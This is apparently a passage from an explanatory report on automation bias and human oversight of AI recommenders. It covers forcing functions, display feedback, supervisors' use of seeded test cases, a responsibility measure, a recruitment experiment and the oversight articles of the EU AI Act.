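*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But these functions don't always work, because requiring people to enter an answer doesn't make them think carefully about it. In a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce the influence of biased or wrong advice, particularly among people who enjoyed hard thinking less.

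In the Mars experiments, participants who had studied the context and committed to an answer first still ended up agreeing with a large share of the AI's wrong advice, so answering first is not enough. The experiments do not show whether it helps, because every group answered first, including the people without context.

Forcing functions can also be unpleasant to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier work in which the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. *Engaging with AI* reports a similar result. When an AI asked users questions, they became more engaged but trusted it less.

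Another problem, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that people get no support while they form their own answer. This matters most for beginners, who may have little basis for one. A possible compromise is to show them part of the AI's solution. In the evidence that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions made people less reliant on wrong answers than no explanation did, but complete solutions worked better.

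Some of the pilots suggested showing recommendations only after they had made up their own minds. One said that a captain should likewise ask for the first officer's opinion before naming a favourite airport, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice first will probably say "let's do it" and may not mention a problem.

Asking for a judgement first could also reveal that a user has misunderstood the display. Suppose one participant in the vehicle task reads the scores correctly and is right 84% of the time, while another mistakenly thinks higher scores are better and is right only 16% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the Recommender's, the first will agree with it on about 67% of missions and the second on about 33%, or roughly 13 and 7 missions out of 20. Software that counted agreements could ask the second participant to check how the scores work. This idea is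 untested, and the prompt should be about reading the scores, since a participant who often disagrees may have good reasons.

### Feedback on operation

Feedback on operation tells users what they have done with the recommender and whether they used it as the designers intended. For example, the software could repeat the user's inputs in plain words, show whether it can handle the case, or let the user undo a step. None of the experiments described here tested whether any of these features reduces users' doubt about whether they are using the recommender correctly.

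We can use the simple decision rule to estimate roughly how much such feedback might help. The user in the earlier example was right 80% of the time alone and thought there was a 60% chance that they were using the recommender correctly, in which case it was right 90% of the time. If the screen reliably showed whether they were using it correctly, they could follow it when they were and use their own judgment when they weren't. They would then be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of the time. If the screen also helped them fix the mistake, they would be right 90% of the time.

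A message that reassures every user would do harm. If the screen showed "Ready" whatever the user had done, and the user believed they were using the recommender correctly as a result, they would always follow its advice and be right only 74% of the time, the recommender's effective accuracy in that example.

The simplest design repeats the inputs. Before a participant in the vehicle task commits to a plan, the screen could read "You are sending the aerial vehicle. Its time score is 12. Lower is better." This would help the participant catch a wrong click and remind them how to read the scores. It would not show whether the aerial vehicle is the better choice, and the wording should not suggest that it does.

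Some systems go further and let users change the inputs to see how the output changes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), some participants could switch on or off the features that an AI had detected in an email and see whether its classification changed. In the vehicle task, a user could remove the rain and see whether Plan A stayed the same. If it did, either the rain was too slight to matter or the Recommender had missed it.

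The airline pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations. Some relaxed criteria they thought unimportant because the software had not proposed the airport they preferred. When that airport then came up, they took this as confirmation, but the new recommendation partly reflected their own opinion. Listing the changes beside the new recommendation would at least make this visible.

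The pilots' comments are also the closest evidence on whether users want to know what a recommender covers. Only three of the 32 wondered why the software had made a particular recommendation, while 17 wanted to know exactly what it had considered. They asked, for example, whether the flight time included the approach to the airport and the fuel figure included the final reserve. A pilot who misunderstands the fuel figure could misapply an accurate recommendation. Zhang and colleagues summarise the pilots' main question as "How does the information fit my intention?"

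Telling people about these limits in advance may not be enough. The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only what was in the table, which did not include traffic. Six of the eight pilots given recommendations still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. A line beside the recommendation that read "Does not consider traffic at the airport" might have worked better, because users would not have to notice that something was missing. But designers can only list the gaps they know about, and users would soon ignore a long list of warnings.

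A general label such as "within scope" has a similar weakness. Software can easily check whether it covers an aircraft's type, but it can't easily detect when an unusual event, such as a sudden closure that sends every aircraft to the same airport, has made its usual criteria misleading.

Undo should make it safer for new users to try things out, provided that the action can be reversed, unlike landing an aircraft at the wrong airport. It also depends on users realising they have made a mistake. The medical participants could change any label at any time but still left many wrong ones in place.

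Published guidelines support some of these ideas. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to identify where errors come from and to give users a way forward when something fails. It also notes that people's expectations affect what they regard as an error. The advice suits a recommender, where a bad outcome could come from the software, the user's judgement or a wrong setting, but a guideline is not evidence that a design works.

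Researchers could test these proposals fairly easily using the interview questions in *MedEasy* (2026), which describes a simulator for practising consultations with AI patients. The questions cover whether users were uncertain, whether they attributed the problem to the medical case, their own reasoning or the system, and whether it was clear that the system had recorded their actions.

In the vehicle task, half of the new users could get a display that repeats their inputs and explains the scores, while the other half get the ordinary display. After each mission, everyone would choose which of two bars showed the better score and rate how sure they were. A good design would make people surer when they had read the bars correctly and less sure when they had not. If it made everyone surer, people who had misread the bars would lose the doubt that might have led some of them to find their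 mistake.

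## What a supervisor needs to oversee the recommender and its users

If a user misreads a display and no longer doubts their interpretation, they won't ask for help. The supervisor, who oversees the recommender and its use, may then have to find the mistake.

### Two supervisory roles

Some supervisors decide on every recommendation themselves, as participants did in the vehicle task, where no vehicle left until they chose a plan. Others, such as the head of a recruitment team whose staff shortlist applicants with software, oversee a recommender that other people use. One person may do both jobs, but they require different information, powers and amounts of time.

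| | Decides on each recommendation | Oversees other people's use |
|---|---|---|
| Must see | The proposal, the evidence for it, and any sign that the case does not suit the recommender | Which advice users accepted, whether it was right, and what they checked first |
| Must be able to | Reject or change the proposal, or get help | Retrain users, change the display or the procedure, and suspend the recommender |
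| Must have time to | Check the evidence before the deadline | Review cases and find the cause of mistakes before they multiply |

A supervisor doesn't have time to repeat every user's work. Suppose ten users each handle 100 recommendations a day, and reviewing one takes a minute. Reviewing them all would take more than 16 hours. Reviewing a random 5% would take 50 minutes but cover only about five cases from each user. If the recommender is right 90% of the time, the supervisor would need about 20 working days to see ten wrong recommendations among any one user's cases.

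### Why agreement rates mislead

The agreement rate, the share of recommendations a user accepts, is the easiest figure to collect because software can record it without anyone knowing the right answers. For the same reason, it does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

Suppose two users each get 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85 | 79 |
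| Rejected right advice (disuse) | 5 | 11 |
| Accepted wrong advice (misuse) | 3 | 9 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 7 | 1 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% |

Users A and B both agree with the recommender 88% of the time. But A accepts 30% of the wrong advice and rejects about 6% of the right advice, while B accepts 90% of the wrong advice and rejects about 12% of the right advice.

If each case has only two options, A makes 92 correct decisions and B makes 80. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 90, so A does better than the recommender alone and B does worse.

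B rejected 11 right recommendations and 1 wrong one, which is about what someone rejecting 12 at random would do on average. The rejections might reassure a supervisor, but they are little evidence that B is thinking independently.

A target agreement rate would not ensure that users accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. If the recommender is right 90% of the time, a supervisor might want users to agree with it 90% of the time. Out of 100 recommendations, a user could meet that target by accepting 80 of the 90 right ones and all 10 wrong ones.

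The agreement rate is useful mainly as a signal to investigate. If someone who usually accepts 88% of recommendations starts accepting 99%, the recommender may have improved, or the user may have stopped checking them.

### Seeded test cases and later outcomes

To judge how well users rely on the recommender, the supervisor needs to know which recommendations were right. One way to find out is to use seeded test cases, which look ordinary but have answers the supervisor already knows.

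Ten test cases with wrong advice would usually be enough to tell A from B. A supervisor who retrains anyone who accepts at least seven of the ten has about a 1% chance of retraining A and about a 1% chance of missing B. Smaller differences require many more cases. By the usual statistical standards, a supervisor would need nearly 300 wrong recommendations per user to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who accepts 20% of them from someone who accepts 30%.

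Some test cases should contain correct advice, because otherwise a user who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The cases with wrong advice should cover each kind of mistake the recommender makes. The software has to withdraw each test case before anyone acts on it.

Test cases can change the behaviour they measure. Adding ten wrong recommendations to the original 100 lowers the recommender's accuracy from 90% to 82% (90 of 110). In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile when accuracy was below 87.5%, so a user who notices the extra mistakes has good reason to check more. The supervisor may welcome the extra checking, but the results will then overstate how careful the user is on ordinary days.

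After a test case, a supervisor can also ask users what the display showed, to find out whether those who accepted bad advice misread the screen or didn't look at it.

A supervisor can learn from how real cases turn out, but often only for the recommendations that users accepted. For example, an employer finds out how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed.

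Suppose users A and B each accept 88 of 100 recommendations, and the supervisor later learns the outcomes of the ones they accepted. Three of A's and nine of B's were wrong, which shows greater misuse by B. The supervisor still can't measure disuse, because nobody knows which of the 12 recommendations each user rejected were right. If a separate review shows that 90 of the 100 were right, the supervisor can calculate how many right recommendations each user rejected. A accepted 85 and so rejected 5, while B accepted 79 and rejected 11.

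Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, and they partly reflect luck. A well-chosen employee may leave because of an illness that no recruiter could have predicted. A supervisor can get faster and clearer answers from seeded cases, then use outcomes to check whether those answers hold for real work.

### Cues for changes a supervisor has missed

A supervisor may have the right information on screen and still not look at it in time. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested software for this problem with 25 students, most of them from military training programmes, in a simulated command centre.

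Each student commanded a mission to protect a convoy crossing hostile territory. Three simulated operators controlled uncrewed aircraft that searched for missiles, and the student followed their progress on large displays. The student could stop or reroute the convoy, reassign aircraft, and help an operator who took more than 30 seconds to identify a threat. This was closer to overseeing other people's work than to accepting or rejecting recommendations.

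An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze on the main map. If the commander missed a critical change for three seconds, such as the loss of an aircraft, the software displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. It showed nothing if the commander was already looking at the relevant area. Each participant did one mission with these cues and one without, in varying order, and had to leave each mission twice to do other work. The experiment did not vary people's doubt about whether they were using the displays correctly.

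The mission score combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late strikes on enemy targets. Overall, participants scored significantly higher with the cues, but only those who did the mission without cues first showed a clear gain. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both missions.

Jei and colleagues suggest that the group that started without cues benefited from practice as well as the cues. If the cues add 5 points and practice adds another 5, this group will gain 10 points in its second mission. People who start with cues will gain 5 points from practice but lose 5 when the cues disappear, so their scores will not change, even though the cues help both groups equally.

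Another possibility is that the cues help only people who already know the task, since a beginner may see a flashing box and not know how to respond. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers caution that the benefit may not extend to novices.

It is also unclear how the cues helped, because 88% of participants reported not noticing them. The researchers suggest that people may have responded to them unconsciously, but say this needs more study. The cues did not significantly reduce the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption. Participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health when they had cues, but this may be because the convoy was taking less damage.

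Software of this kind also counts a change as noticed once someone has looked at it, so it would not have helped the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

### Formal authority and actual influence

A person can have the final say on every recommendation and still contribute little to the result. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure that contribution. They call it responsibility, but they mean a person's causal share in a decision, not blame or legal liability. Their formula is

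responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here, *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the aid's output. The entropy *H*(*X*) measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will choose, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) measures the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the aid recommends. Responsibility is 0 if the person always follows the aid, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 (100%) if the person's choices are unrelated to the aid's output.

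Suppose the aid recommends each of two options half the time, and the person is equally likely to disagree with either. If they agree with the aid in a proportion *a* of cases, their responsibility is

−*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

With 99% agreement, this is about 8%. With 88% agreement, it is about 53%.

Under these assumptions, users A and B both have a responsibility of 53%, even though A does better than the recommender and B does worse. The measure shows how far a user's choices depart from the recommender's advice, not whether departing from it was wise. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has a responsibility of 100%, while someone who carefully works out every answer has a responsibility of 0% if they and the recommender are always right.

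Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students in Tel Aviv, who acted as factory inspectors. The students saw rectangles of different heights, and taller ones were more likely to be defective. A red or green light showed whether an aid had classified the item as defective or intact. The students could accept or reject any item, whatever the light showed, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

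The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the other half. Everyone used two aids, one right 87% of the time and the other 69%. The experiment therefore varied how good the people and the aids were, but not whether people felt unsure about using the aid. The table compares the students' responsibility with that of an ideal user, who would combine both sources of information perfectly.

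| Rectangles | Aid | Ideal user's responsibility | Students' responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Better | 47% | 60% |

Students with hard rectangles should have left almost every decision to the better aid, but they often overruled it. Their detection scores, converted into percentages, suggest that they were right about 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the aid alone. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability.

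Every student could reject any recommendation, so they all had the same formal authority. But those given hard rectangles and the better aid had little useful influence, because their own information was worse than the aid's. An employer who told them to overrule it more often would probably get worse decisions. To contribute more, they would need better information of their own, such as a second measurement of each item.

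How much a person has to decide also depends on the kind of mistakes the aid makes. Douer and Meyer designed a second experiment with an aid that showed a red light for almost every defective item but also for 65% of the intact ones, so only about half of its red lights were correct. For people with hard rectangles, their model predicts that an ideal user of this aid would have a responsibility of 73%, compared with 12% for the better aid in the first experiment. Someone overseeing this aid should spend their time on the red lights, since its green lights are correct 99% of the time.

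People seem to recognise when an aid leaves them little to do. In the first experiment, students given hard rectangles rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with the better aid and 4.3 with the weaker one. Students also thought another person would be less responsible for the process when using the better aid. A manager who names someone as responsible for a very accurate recommender therefore cannot assume the person will feel responsible.

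### Warning people or making them responsible

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce automation bias in recruitment (*Check the box!*, 2023). They asked 93 people in Austria, mostly students, to imagine working in human resources. For each of two jobs, an AI dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to select five.

The researchers planted three errors in each task, much as a supervisor might insert test cases. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

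All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

| Average result | Basic description | Error warning | Responsibility |
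|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Own rating of decisions, out of five | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The error warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, people who had read the warning opened more of the detailed pages, and for the second, they spent longer on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But they did not choose significantly more suitable applicants than people who had read only the basic description.

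The instructions about responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not significantly increase their checking. One possible reason is that they told people to check without saying that the dashboard might be wrong. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka and others in which people held accountable for their overall performance checked more and made better decisions. Accountability may therefore work only in some forms.

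People who checked more tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49. This doesn't prove that checking improved their choices, since careful people may both check more and choose better. On average, the basic group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, so the instructions had little room to improve choices.

People who had read the error warning rated their own decisions significantly higher than the basic group rated theirs, although their choices were no better. Two of the four rating questions asked whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments, so the higher score may partly reflect their extra checking. A supervisor who judged the warning by staff's self-ratings would overestimate its effect on their decisions.

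### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them at work. Of the systems it permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest rules. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as selecting job applicants (listed in Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (covered by Annex I).

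Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
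- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) legally requires organisations that use these systems to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. The organisations must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need.

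The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. As of October 2026, neither article applies yet. They will apply to high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to those under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

The rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, for certain products where other EU law provides at least equal protection.

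Article 4 imposes a broader duty to staff, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Since the amendment, it has required providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account what staff already know and how they will use the system. It does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so an organisation could meet this duty by offering a suitable course, even if some staff still misread the display afterwards.

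### Which duties people can perform

Interpreting output correctly is probably the easiest duty to test, although a test covers only what the trainer thinks to ask.

People can also learn a system's limits, but they don't always apply what they have learned, as the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover showed.

A supervisor with records from many users is better placed to detect a decline in the recommender's performance than a single user, who may need dozens of cases to notice one. If ten users each handle 100 cases a day and their supervisor learns the outcomes, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% will be obvious within a day, because about 200 of the 1,000 recommendations will be wrong instead of 100.

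Awareness of automation bias has the weakest support as a safeguard. Warnings were not enough in either the recruitment experiment or the Berlin experiments, and people can't identify which recommendations are wrong just by knowing about the bias.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act lists competence, training, authority and support as things a supervisor needs. The support should include enough time to review each case and independent evidence, including information the recommender lacks. A supervisor who has only a few seconds per case, or who sees only the recommender's own summary, can easily override a recommendation but will struggle to tell which ones to override.

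There is less evidence about stopping a system, because the Berlin students who coped without their aids had recently practised by hand. An organisation that expects staff to manage without a recommender should have them practise doing so, and decide in advance how many errors would justify switching it off.

Articles 14 and 26 do not require organisations to measure how often their staff accept wrong advice. A deployer could train user B, authorise B to overrule the recommender and record a reassuring agreement rate of 88%. It would still need test cases or outcome data to discover that B accepts nine in ten of the recommender's mistakes.
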